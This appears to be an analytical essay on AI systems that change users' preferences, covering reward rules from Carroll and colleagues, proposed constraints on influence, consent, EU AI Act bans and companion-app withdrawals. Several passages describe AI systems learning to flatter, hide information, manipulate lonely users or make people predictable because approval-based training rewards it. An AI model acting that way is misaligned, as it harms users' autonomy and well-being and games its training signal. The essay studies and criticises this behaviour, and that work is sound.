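The simplest example in the paper has one person, Bob, and a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. One step of exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and one step without it turns him back. The original Bob scores exposure at −100 and inaction at 10, while the converted Bob scores them at 100 and −100. Each Bob also has preferences about what the system should do when he thinks differently, so the original Bob doesn't want it to show him conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them.

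Suppose the designer scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment, a rule called real-time reward. If the system exposes him at every one of H steps, the first step costs 100 and each of the others earns 100. The total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

Inaction earns 10H over H steps. Over two steps it earns 20 and exposure earns 0, but over three steps exposure earns 100 to inaction's 30, and its lead keeps growing as H increases.

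Initial reward scores every step by what Bob wanted at the start, and final reward by what he wants at the end. Over ten steps, the totals are as follows.

| Rule | Constant exposure | Inaction | The system's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | −1,000 | 100 | Inaction |
| Real-time reward | 800 | 100 | Exposure |
| Final reward | 1,000 | 100 | Exposure |

Final reward is the most permissive of the three. It favours exposure even when there is only one step, because the converted Bob scores his own conversion at 100. It relies on later approval, and nothing stops the system from producing that approval.

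Initial reward protects Bob, but only because the designer happened to learn his preferences before his conversion. If the designer had learned them afterwards, the system would keep him converted, and would convert him again if he lost his new beliefs. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Initial reward can also lead people into lives they hate, so approval in advance isn't enough, just as approval afterwards isn't enough in Bob's case. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though, once he is a poet, he scores every step at −10.

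Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, called unambiguous desirability. Every self that Bob could become must judge the system's policy to be at least as good as inaction. If several policies pass, the system should choose one that no other passing policy can improve on for one self without being worse for another. The original Bob scores ten steps of exposure at −1,000 and ten steps of inaction at 100, so exposure fails. Even a single step would fail, because he always prefers inaction. The rule is safe but not neutral between the two Bobs. The converted Bob scores ten steps of inaction at −1,000, but his objection has no effect because inaction is the standard that other policies have to meet.

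Existing training methods roughly resemble some of these rules. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over a long period counts each click when it happens, which is close to real-time reward. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished answers. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. A chatbot trained this way can raise its score by flattering people or hiding information from them.

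A harsher score from the original Bob would only delay the problem with real-time reward. If he scored the first exposure at −8,000 because he would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, exposure would still have the higher total over any period longer than 90 steps. He could choose an even lower score for longer periods, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding up their scores also assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute.

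Designers also can't reliably solve the problem by making the system plan less far ahead. A system that looked only two steps ahead would leave Bob alone under real-time reward. But a system that uses clickbait gets its reward at the first click and loses users' trust only later, so a short-sighted system would choose clickbait and a more far-sighted one might not.

### The same numbers for a craving drug

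Suppose that Bob is a drinker, each step is a week, and the system's influence is an injection that stops his craving for that week. The craving returns if he misses a dose. While he craves alcohol, he wants everyone to leave him alone, so he scores a week with an injection at −100 and a week without one at 10. Once treated, he is relieved, and he scores a week with an injection at 100 and a week without one at −100. He also thinks he should have been given the drug even while he was refusing it.

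All the totals stay the same, so real-time and final reward still favour the injections, while initial reward and the rule that every self must agree still favour leaving him alone. Yet many people who wanted the system to leave the first Bob alone will want it to treat the second.

Carroll and colleagues make this point with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want this now, but once she has some energy she favours nudges, including for times when she is tired. The numbers are the same as in the conspiracy example. If it is right to leave Bob alone and right to nudge Diana, no rule that depends only on the numbers can give the right answer in both cases. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging Diana is right. They call it hard to assess, consider leaving her alone roughly acceptable, and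 worry about paternalism.

The two Bobs differ partly in that the first presumably ends up with false beliefs. In the model, θ covers beliefs as well as preferences, so a man who has been misled is represented in the same way as a man whose tastes have changed. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in someone's reward function. They say the same of passing bodily states, which might include an evening's craving, but they point out that current methods for learning what people want mix beliefs, bodily states and preferences together.

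False beliefs can't be the whole explanation, though. If the system had made Bob a fan of a football team he used to despise, many people would still object, even though he would believe nothing false. For the drinker, it also matters whether he asked for the injections last month, and whether his refusal reflects a settled view of his life or just how he feels that evening. A designer could add these facts to the model, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could include everything relevant for a system that must handle all kinds of people and situations.

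The model also can't directly represent second-order desires. Bob can score an injection, but he can't separately score becoming a man who doesn't want a drink, so −100 could mean that he hates needles or that he values his craving. Each θ also has only one reward function. If the designer inferred it from behaviour alone, Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts would get the same reward function, since both always take the drug. Carroll and colleagues recognise part of this problem and suggest letting reward functions evaluate the move from one reward function to another. This would let people express preferences about their own preferences or how they change, which the AI literature calls meta-preferences.

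### Five limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that a rule requiring every possible self to agree would often recommend doing nothing. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and that designers should limit how the systems do so. In their model, the system tries to increase its estimate of a person's well-being but may use only policies that meet five constraints: inner coherence, reflective endorsement, bounded influence, epistemic integrity and empowerment under uncertainty. They call these constraints "meta-preferences", although designers would set them and users might not share them.

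Reflective endorsement is the closest to the test that clinicians could use, but it relies only on later approval. Kanwal and Tran write it as

J = D(τ; θ(T)),

where τ is everything that happened during the interaction, θ(T) is the person's preferences at the end, and D measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back. J must stay within a set tolerance. The converted Bob looks back with no dissatisfaction at all, so his conversion passes. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a period of time. That would help only if the period included some time when Bob was not under the system's influence.

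Bounded influence is meant to catch what later approval misses. It compares the person's preferences under the AI's policy, π, with what they would have been under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ(t) | π], E[θ(t) | π₀]).

Here E is the expected, or average, preference state at time t, and d is a measure of distance. The designer sets a total budget B and a cap δ, and requires that

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t.

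Suppose the original Bob is at 0 and the converted Bob is at 1. Constant exposure keeps him at a distance of 1 from the baseline from the first step onward. Over ten steps these distances add up to 10, so a budget of 3 would rule it out. But the same budget would rule out ten weekly injections for the drinker, because they move him just as far from his untreated state.

The formula has two other faults. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but Δ(t) measures how far someone has moved from the baseline by time t. With a cap of 0.5, a sudden jump of 0.4 would pass, while a slow drift of 0.1 a step would fail at the sixth step. A limit on speed would have to compare each step with the one before. The formula also compares averages, so it can miss influence entirely. If a system were equally likely to push a user from 0 to 1 or to −1, the average would stay at 0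 and the system would use none of its budget, even though it was certain to change him.

The most serious difficulty for addiction is the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention, while suitable for limiting manipulation, is insufficient when someone's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. Intervening may then be necessary to preserve the person's agency. They allow other baselines, such as a human tutor when the system is an AI tutor. For the drinker, the baseline could be what a good doctor would do, in which case the injections might use none of the budget. But the formula can't be applied with that baseline until someone decides whether a good doctor would inject a man who refuses, which is what Caplan and his critics disagree about.

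Epistemic integrity does distinguish the two Bobs. Kanwal and Tran represent beliefs separately from preferences and require that, on average, the system doesn't increase factual error in the beliefs that shape what someone wants. Conspiracy theories would usually violate this constraint, but an injection that stops a craving wouldn't necessarily. The constraint might also apply to a companion app that lets lonely users believe it misses them, but it wouldn't help the new football fan.

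Inner coherence requires that a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values don't conflict too much over time. A drug that weakened the craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict would reduce this conflict, but so would one that made him stop caring about sobriety. Kanwal and Tran prefer to bring a person's goals into line with her deeper commitments, but their formula measures only the amount of conflict, so it would give a good score to a system that turned unwilling addicts into willing ones.

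Under the remaining constraint, a system that is unsure what a user wants should keep her options open rather than commit her to its best guess. This could protect a user whose feelings about her AI companion are still changing. But the system may become more certain because it has made her easier to predict, and the constraint then weakens.

### Change that people direct themselves

Nora Ammann thinks that how a change came about, including whether the drinker asked for his injections, should decide whether it is legitimate. In *1. Premise one*, part of a series of essays on what she calls the Value Change Problem, Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable. She still considers some ways of changing them illegitimate. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she calls a change illegitimate when something significantly impedes people's ability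 to determine it for themselves and to correct its course.

Ammann's examples all involve people who come to love jazz. Daniel dozes off at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz and may be delighted that they do, but only Daniel directed the change and could have stopped at any point. Finley comes to love jazz because a recommender system keeps showing videos about it. Ammann considers this case ambiguous. Finley had no prior interest in jazz, and the platform's design served the company, but a stream of videos is much less coercive than a cult.

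Like Christman's and Mele's tests, this standard takes a person's history into account, so it can distinguish people whose numbers in the dynamic-reward model are identical. A change in a drinker's preferences would pass if he sought out the injections and could stop them. It would fail if doctors injected him despite his refusal, even if he later thanked them. Keswani and colleagues reach a similar view about training AI on people's moral judgements. They think a system should ideally follow legitimate changes in those judgements and ignore illegitimate ones, and that this requires understanding what caused each change.

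Ammann's standard gives approval much less weight, which helps when approval is easy to produce. Elsa's enthusiasm doesn't make the cult's methods acceptable. But self-determination has to start somewhere, and an AI system could influence the starting point. Suppose a recommender spends a month placing jazz in the background of videos that Daniel already likes. He then suspects that he is missing something and starts exploring jazz. He directs everything himself from then on, so someone who looked only at that period would find nothing wrong. The standard can deal with this case only if it also covers where his suspicion came from. It can't require the suspicion to be free of all outside influence, though, because people also discover jazz through their friends.

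The ability to correct course raises a similar problem. A stop button on an app would technically meet Ammann's standard, but it wouldn't help someone who, like Claire, doesn't know what is changing her, or someone who no longer wants to go back. The app would serve the standard's purpose only if users knew what it was doing to them and had some time away from it to consider whether they wanted that to continue.

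Ammann also explains how a system could narrow someone's tastes without anyone intending it. A system that has to predict what people want can do better by making them easier to predict. For example, an AI assistant might get better results by steering its user towards always ordering a burger and fries. The user gets what he asks for every time and has no complaint, but he has lost interest in trying new dishes.

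In a reply to this essay, a co-author of earlier work on influence by recommender systems objects that these systems need not make people more predictable. Most of them look only for the item a user is likely to engage with now, and clickbait can make people less predictable later. The reply distinguishes accidental side effects from influence that a system learns because it helps the system meet its objective. The second kind should worry people more as developers train assistants to pursue long-term goals, and it can arise even when the developer wants what is good for the user. Ammann largely agrees, and adds that some of the pressure towards predictability comes from the companies that use these systems to make money. A system may therefore impose a change on someone even if nobody wanted it to.

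### Recommenders that know what people want to want

A recommender could assess what its users think of their own desires, rather than how those desires came to change. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies Frankfurt's idea to social media feeds and argues that today's recommenders frustrate users' second-order desires by design. Brown quotes a simplified formula for ranking posts, in which the probability that the user will like a post has a weight of 1, a comment 3, a share 10 and expected viewing time 4. A post loses points if it looks like clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account. The formula doesn't measure whether users want to be moved by the desires that keep them watching.

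Viewing behaviour doesn't show whether a user endorses the desire behind it. Brown imagines someone who scrolls past one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it and want more. He may also have found it eye-catching but a waste of time, watched it because he hated it, or looked up from his phone to talk to his wife. The recommender records twelve seconds in every case. Brown concludes that a recommender meant to serve second-order desires could hardly avoid asking users about them.

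Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, also argue that it matters which preferences people want to have. Two people may enjoy the same film, but one may be glad of it while the other considers it a guilty pleasure and wishes she didn't enjoy it. People may also dislike exercise and wish they liked it. Ashton and Franklin criticise earlier proposals to penalise a recommender for shifting preferences in ways that wouldn't have happened without it, because some users welcome such shifts. One of the two dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them. If a recipe app gradually changed that, the change would be welcome, even though it would count as unnatural by the earlier standard.

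They also point out that having a guilty pleasure doesn't mean wanting to lose it. A user might be embarrassed by her love of reality television and still not want an app to remove it. A recommender would therefore have to ask both how she feels about the desire and whether she wants to keep it, much as a clinician would before prescribing semaglutide. Ashton and Franklin add that people also have preferences about how their preferences change.

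Designers who knew these things could make a feed show fewer videos to someone who wishes she watched less, even if she clicks on every one. They could also distinguish the mushroom hater from the new football fan, whom a limit on total influence would treat alike if both had moved equally far from where they began. But Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that research on recommenders lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Without one, designers can't assume that satisfying people's meta-preferences instead of their ordinary ones will make them better off. For example, someone with anorexia might sincerely want an app to help her want less food.

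The approach also depends on meta-preferences that the recommender hasn't produced. Ashton and Franklin think these are more stable than ordinary preferences, but admit that a recommender could aim to change them too, and that nobody knows how easy this would be. If it succeeded, it could change what people want with their full approval. Appealing to third-order desires wouldn't solve the problem, because the recommender may be able to influence those too. The regress that troubled Frankfurt's account is harder to dismiss here, because a company whose system talks to someone every day can't assume, as a doctor reasonably can, that nobody has tampered with that person's higher-order desires.

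A recommender can produce second-order desires by accident. Brown describes Farah, a Muslim woman from a conservative family who now considers herself progressive. Her feed is full of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, so she concludes that she is behaving like one. She resolves to spend more time with progressive friends and less with her relatives. But the platform may have shown her those posts only because of the neighbourhood she lives in. If it asked Farah what kind of person she wanted to be, she would sincerely report a wish that had grown stronger because she misread her feed.

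Explaining to Farah why she saw the posts would partly remedy her case by letting her reconsider. Brown doesn't think recommenders' influence on self-understanding is always bad. In another of his examples, Hao, a bisexual man who has long been married to a woman, keeps seeing LGBTQ+ content and begins to think about his bisexuality, which had faded into the background. He had known about it all along, and he can consider what it means to him even if the feed showed him the content only because of his address. His new wish seems more securely his own than Farah's, although a recommender prompted both.

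### Approval as a training target

Dopamine agonists can distort patients' judgement of their own urges, but nobody adjusts the molecule after each dose to increase the patient's approval. Developers do something similar when they train AI systems on users' ratings. Suppose a companion app can respond to lonely users in two ways. If it encourages them to ring a friend, 60 of every 100 benefit and 62 later say they approve. If it says it understands them better than their friends do, 20 benefit and 85 approve. A system trained on later approval will learn the second response because it is rated more highly, even if the system has no plan to manipulate people.

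The same would happen if developers replaced the rating with a question about second-order desires, such as whether users are glad that they want the app's company. This is a better question, but a system trained on the answers would learn to elicit favorable answers from users. Ammann's standard is harder to exploit in this way because it depends on what the system did as well as on what users say. But if developers measured self-determination by asking users whether they felt in control, a system could learn to make them feel in control.

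Developers could therefore keep some evidence of endorsement out of training and use it only to check the result. The most useful evidence would be collected before a person first used the system and during a period when she had stopped using it. Kirk and colleagues collected the first kind before their trial began. An outside researcher could collect the second kind through interviews that don't use the company's chatbot.

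Earlier answers shouldn't simply overrule later ones, because that would lock people into their old preferences. Initial reward does this to Bob if the system meets him after his conversion. People change their minds for good reasons, and will sometimes do so because an AI told them something true. But if a user said in January that she wanted no AI companion and says in June that she is glad to have one, someone other than the companion should ask her what changed her mind.

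## Consent and reversibility as criteria for AI systems

The user who wanted no AI companion in January accepted the app's terms of service when she signed up, but that is a poor substitute for informed consent. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network, and 98 per cent missed clauses in the terms, including one that demanded their first-born child as payment. A doctor starting her on a drug that might change her desires would have told her what to expect, checked that she could decide, and asked for her consent again if the treatment changed.

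### What an app could disclose

Companies could already tell new users something about how their desires might change. For example, a companion app could report that, in Kirk's month-long trial, warm chatbots left people more interested in AI companionship than cold ones did. Users wouldn't learn this from a notice that the companion is software.

The European Commission already treats such information as part of an informed choice. In its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the Commission interprets the bans in the EU's main law on AI. On its interpretation, an informed decision requires people to understand the options, the risks and benefits, and the system's possible effects on their behaviour.

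This information is hard to keep accurate. A leaflet about semaglutide stays true because the molecule doesn't change, but Kirk's team tested one model at five levels of warmth, and a company may replace its model several times a year. An honest notice would name the version that researchers tested and state that the current one may have different effects. Users can still consent, as patients do when they join a trial of a new drug, provided they understand how little is known about the current version's effects.

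### Changes that users ask for

Suppose a man tells an assistant, "Help me drink less." He has named the desire he wants to weaken and endorsed the change in advance, so he can later compare the result with his request. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls this "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals. The paper contrasts it with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals.

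Many changes fit neither description, because nobody set out to change the user's desires. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports on a study in which Anthropic found that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, though users had come for something else. Users' language often became more positive as the conversations went on. That is an encouraging sign about their mood, but it would also happen if they were growing attached.

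One conversation can produce both kinds of change. The man may drink less because he now spends his evenings talking to the assistant instead of going to the bar. He asked for help to stop wanting alcohol, but he may have also acquired a desire to talk to the assistant, much as the Parkinson's patient agreed to take pramipexole but not to start gambling. A doctor who learned of such a side effect would ask whether the patient wanted to continue. An assistant could at least point out that the man has written to it every evening for three weeks.

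Developers also have to decide how an assistant behaves by default. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries would give an AI. Respondents disagreed about whether it should behave like a human, and many distinguished what it should do by default from what it should do on request. The answers averaged only 40 words, so they are first thoughts rather than settled views. Still, they support leaving companionship off until a user asks for it. Users who want a companion can easily turn it on, but if it were on by default, those who didn't notice themselves growing attached couldn't object.

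### When to ask again

The clearest time to ask users to renew consent is when the purpose changes, such as from coaching to companionship. A company could also ask when it replaces the model, because users consented to using the old one. When use rises slowly, there is no obvious time to ask, so the app would need to ask at fixed intervals, perhaps every three months.

How the app asks will affect the answer. If the companion itself asks at midnight whether the user still wants it, she may say yes out of guilt, much as people stay in a conversation when a chatbot seems hurt that they are leaving. A plain email on a Sunday morning would put less pressure on her. It could include what she wrote in January, since people may not notice how much their views have changed. If she doesn't reply, the app could return to its less personal default instead of treating her silence as agreement.

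Frequently asking people about their desires would defeat the purpose, because they would soon click through a weekly question without reading it, as they do with cookie banners.

### Who would assess capacity?

Doctors presume that an adult can decide about treatment, but they can investigate if they see reason for doubt. Companies also presume that their users can decide for themselves, but usually have no one who can investigate. An AI assistant might notice some warning signs, such as a user who says he is drunk, or one who has slept three hours a night all week and is giving away her savings.

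Even a good detector of incapacity would make many mistakes across a large number of users. Suppose that on a given evening 100 of 10,000 users lack the capacity to make a particular decision. A system that identifies 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else will flag 90 people correctly and 495 incorrectly, so about 85 per cent of the users it flags will be able to decide. Overriding a user's choice on that evidence would be wrong, but the system could reasonably slow down, ask what she expects to happen, or suggest talking to someone she trusts.

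A company also has reasons to assess capacity badly. It might be too quick to find that a customer can consent when it wants to sell her a subscription, or that she can't when it wants to avoid a lawsuit. Doctors have conflicts of interest too, but a patient can ask for a second opinion from someone who works elsewhere.

### Alice's two requests

Carroll and colleagues ask whether Alice's assistant should follow her original instruction to refuse unhealthy food or respect her autonomy now that she wants fast food.

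The usual medical rule favours the later request, since a patient with capacity can revoke an advance directive and hunger doesn't remove capacity. But doctors who enforce a directive may have to restrain a patient or inject her against her will, whereas Alice's assistant would only be declining to help. Its refusal would delay her by a few minutes if she can ring the restaurant herself, but it would be much closer to confinement if the assistant controls her bank card and every delivery app on her phone.

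What happened between Alice's two requests matters more than which came last. If her doctor has told her that she no longer needs the diet, her old instruction no longer serves a purpose. If she is merely tired and hungry after work, her new request is the kind she had in mind when she wrote the instruction.

Alice's request means something different if the assistant has spent months soothing her worries about her health. Asking about consent helps here because it focuses on what Alice authorised. She wanted help to eat better, and never asked the assistant to stop her caring about how she eats. A therapist could properly help a patient worry less about food, but only if the patient had come for that.

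An assistant can also follow early instructions too faithfully. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences he had when he started. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot may keep encouraging them even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Charlie's original instructions should therefore expire after a set time, just as Alice's should have some protection from a passing mood.

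Carroll and colleagues are somewhat reassured that people help each other acceptably without a theory of changing preferences. A friend in the assistant's position would probably remind Alice of what she had said, suggest waiting a while, and help if she still wanted the burger.

### Terms of a Ulysses contract with an assistant

Alice's instruction is a simple Ulysses contract, but it leaves too much open. A usable version would need to settle:

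- which requests it covers, such as takeaway burgers but not dinner with friends;
- whether the assistant may remind her, delay the order, refuse it, or also block other ways of ordering;
- which exceptions apply, including medical ones, since someone with diabetes may urgently need sugar;
- how she can revoke the contract, and how long revocation takes;
- when it expires, and whether she must renew it after experiencing a refusal;
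- who else can see it or change it, including the company and her insurer;
- what happens to it if the company replaces the model or she moves to another service.

The delay before revocation takes effect provides most of the contract's protection. The drinker in the earlier example reversed his preference about three hours before the drink. If Alice discounts the future as he does, and values the burger and her health as he values the drink and a clear head, a four-hour delay would be enough. When she considers revoking, a burger four hours away is worth 30 / 3, or 10, to her, and feeling well twelve hours after that is worth 100 / 9, or about 11, so she would keep the contract. If she were twice as impatient, four hours would be slightly too short.

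A delay also helps distinguish a craving from a change of mind. If Alice has really reconsidered her diet, she will still want to end the contract tomorrow, and she will have missed only one burger by waiting. Allcott's participants accepted a similar delay when they used a tool whose daily limits took effect the next day.

The paternalism objection is that a machine is refusing to help a competent adult get a legal meal. Alice can reply in the morning that she wrote the rule herself, but the desire for the burger is also hers, and when she is hungry she may resent a rule she wrote when she wasn't. Laukkonen and colleagues warn more generally that AI meant to help people flourish can become paternalistic if it contains hidden value judgements and pushes users towards a narrow set of values.

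The objection is weak against a contract that Alice designed, can end by tomorrow and can get around tonight. It is much stronger if the company wrote the contract and applied it to everyone because fast food is unhealthy. If an insurer offered Alice a discount for signing, the case would fall somewhere in between, and if she couldn't afford insurance without the discount, her position would begin to resemble mandated treatment.

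### Preferences about how preferences change

Alice might want to like vegetables but not want her assistant to shame her into liking them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call the first want a meta-preference, since it concerns which preferences she has, and the second a "preference-change preference", since it concerns how she comes to have them. They argue that a change can satisfy a person's meta-preferences and still be wrong because of the method.

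Franklin and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to subliminal methods because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. On his account, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are fine. Franklin and colleagues also cite Cass Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. They take the idea of "sludge" from Richard Thaler, which includes making something slow or complicated to stop people doing what is good for them, such as a cancellation page with six screens. They suggest auditing products to find and remove such features.

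This advice doesn't quite match their definition. They say that people have strong reason to prefer methods that aren't manipulative, serve their interests and help them towards their own goals, but the definition depends on the preferences people actually have. A smoker may want a hypnotist to take away her craving and have no wish to reflect on it. By their definition, her preference-change preference permits hypnosis. Mele's account would permit it too, because she arranged the bypassing herself.

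For an AI product, it is more useful to ask users about methods separately from goals. An assistant helping a man drink less could ask whether it may send reminders, praise him, compare him with other users, mention his children, or use what he once told it about his father. Two people with the same goal may well give different answers. Observing their behavior won't reveal those answers, because a message that makes a man feel guilty may be very effective at getting him to drink less even if he would have forbidden it.

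Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference. If Alice loves her Friday burger but only vaguely wishes she liked vegetables, her assistant has little reason to interfere.

### What European law forbids

Franklin and colleagues took Article 5 of the draft AI Act, which banned harmful subliminal techniques, as a sign that lawmakers also cared about methods. Parliament and the EU's governments widened the ban before adopting the Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

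The current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act after its amendment in July 2026. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system only if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
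3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendment left both bans unchanged and added two others, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for the new bans.

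Like a preference-change preference, Article 5(1)(a) concerns the method of influence, but it applies only where there is significant harm. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer users away from smoking. It considers the chatbot unlikely to cause significant harm, because the benefits to users' health outweigh some temporary discomfort. In this example, users need not have asked for help. If Frankfurt's willing addict were a smoker, the chatbot could remove a desire he was happy with, by a method he couldn't detect, without breaching Article 5, though other laws might still protect him.

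Consent does count elsewhere in the guidelines. The Commission accepts subliminal techniques for language learning if the system is transparent and the user freely chooses it. It also accepts them for treating mental illness if the treatment meets legal and medical standards, including explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative.

The Commission discusses two companion apps, only one of which is a candidate for prohibition. That app uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encourages behaviour resembling addiction, and may lead to suicide or harm to others. The other has a human-like manner that makes it more appealing and increases use, but it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Since Kirk's team found no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month, a moderately warm chatbot would probably be lawful even if it made some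 sceptics want AI companionship.

These protections only partly cover loneliness. The Commission doesn't count it as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely, though a company that exploits it may still break Article 5(1)(a). Lonely people are likely to be among those most attracted to companion apps. The Commission is stricter about training. A system that learns to manipulate people because manipulation earns better human feedback can break the law even if its developer never intended this. Incidental manipulation isn't prohibited if the developer has taken suitable precautions.

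### What developers promise

AI companies have also adopted policies on reliance and engagement. Anthropic writes that Claude should avoid sycophancy and "fostering excessive engagement" when people ask it for guidance. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes work to make Claude less likely to tell people what they want to hear, and to make it empathetic and honest about its limitations in emotional conversations.

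*Our approach to the Model Spec* explains OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI wants its models to benefit the user without pursuing revenue as a goal of their own. The company also treats emotional reliance on ChatGPT as a safety risk, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. It trains the model to discourage exclusive attachment, and clinicians helped define what counts as unhealthy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update to the Model Spec clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers.

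These policies address influence that Article 5 would often allow, since a user can become too reliant on a chatbot without suffering significant harm. But "excessive" and "unhealthy" need a standard, and one based on hours of use would not distinguish a widower who enjoys his evening conversations from a teenager who keeps trying to quit.

Discouraging attachment also influences what people want. If the widower's chatbot keeps suggesting that he join a club, he may come to want less of its company. OpenAI is entitled to decide that its product shouldn't be anyone's only friend, just as a barman may refuse to serve another drink. But it would be better if OpenAI told him openly that the chatbot will do this, so that he can accept it or choose another product.

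Company policies are no substitute for a user's consent. Anthropic can revise its constitution for Claude, and OpenAI can revise its Model Spec, so a user who liked the policy in force when he joined has no assurance that it will last.

### What deleting an account leaves behind

A user can stop using an AI system more easily than she can stop taking almost any drug. She can delete its memory of her and close her account the same day, after which it can't influence her further. In Pugh's terms, she controls when the intervention ends, but this does not guarantee that her earlier desires will return.

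Deleting the system's memory leaves her own memories of it intact, and she may still reach for her phone at ten every evening. The deletion might even make things worse, because once the companion no longer uses her name, she could miss the old one and still want companionship just as much. Or she could quickly replace it with another app, as Hwang's study suggests.

The best evidence on what users lose by leaving an AI system comes from cases in which companies made the decision for them. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay. One user told Reuters that his companion was now "a shell of her former self", and moderators of the main Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. The following month, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

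OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users had valued the older model's warmth, and after widespread protests the company restored it for paying customers within days. When OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That suggests most people had moved on, though 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users is still a great many people. Free users could no longer choose GPT-4o, so the figure doesn't measure how many of them missed it.

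Banks (2024), in *Deletion, Departure, Death*, surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that was closing down. Their reactions ranged from indifference to deep grief. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service, so for them ending the intervention had not ended their desire for the companion.

None of this shows how hard it is to leave by choice. These users lost something they still wanted, as a woman would if her health service stopped paying for semaglutide. People who post about a loss are probably more upset than those who don't. The users' grief does show that a company can impose a painful change by withdrawing a product as well as by designing one.

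Tapering, a practice from medicine, offers a partial remedy. A company could announce a closure months ahead, let users keep their conversations, and make the old model available for fewer hours each week. This might not work, because a gradual withdrawal may just prolong the distress. To find out, the company could randomly assign consenting users to a gradual or an abrupt withdrawal after the same notice, then ask both groups six months later what they missed.

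### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A patient on baclofen has a doctor who owes him a personal duty and can see how he looks, talk to his wife or send him to a colleague. Most users of an AI companion have nobody in that role. The clinicians who advised OpenAI helped define unhealthy attachment, but they don't examine the people who may have it.

Companies can also release a model without first testing how it changes what people want. Semaglutide went through controlled trials before regulators approved it, whereas Kirk's team studied a trait that many released chatbots already had. Companies know how to run such experiments, because they routinely show different versions of a product to different users. In 2012, Facebook altered the emotional content of 689,003 people's news feeds for a week, and people who saw fewer positive posts wrote very slightly less positive posts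 themselves. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, who published the results in 2014, treated users' acceptance of the site's data policy as informed consent. The same method could measure changes in what people want, but it would need better consent than acceptance of a data policy.

Drug companies, like AI companies, have a commercial interest in continued use. Novo Nordisk earns more if patients stay on semaglutide for life, but a doctor usually decides whether to prescribe it, and a regulator decides whether the company may sell it. A companion app's maker sells the product, sets the dose and monitors the effects. Anthropic writes that it wants to avoid AI that exploits users' emotions for engagement or revenue, whether because of its training or its creators' business incentives.

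Continuous adjustment may be the difference that most complicates consent. An adaptive brain stimulator also responds to the patient from moment to moment, but it does so within limits set by doctors and to relieve a symptom the patient wants relieved. A chatbot responds to everything a user tells it, and its developer may be training later versions to keep her attention. Two people who sign up for the same app on the same day could therefore have different experiences months later, so the average result of a trial would be a weaker guide to what either of them can expect.

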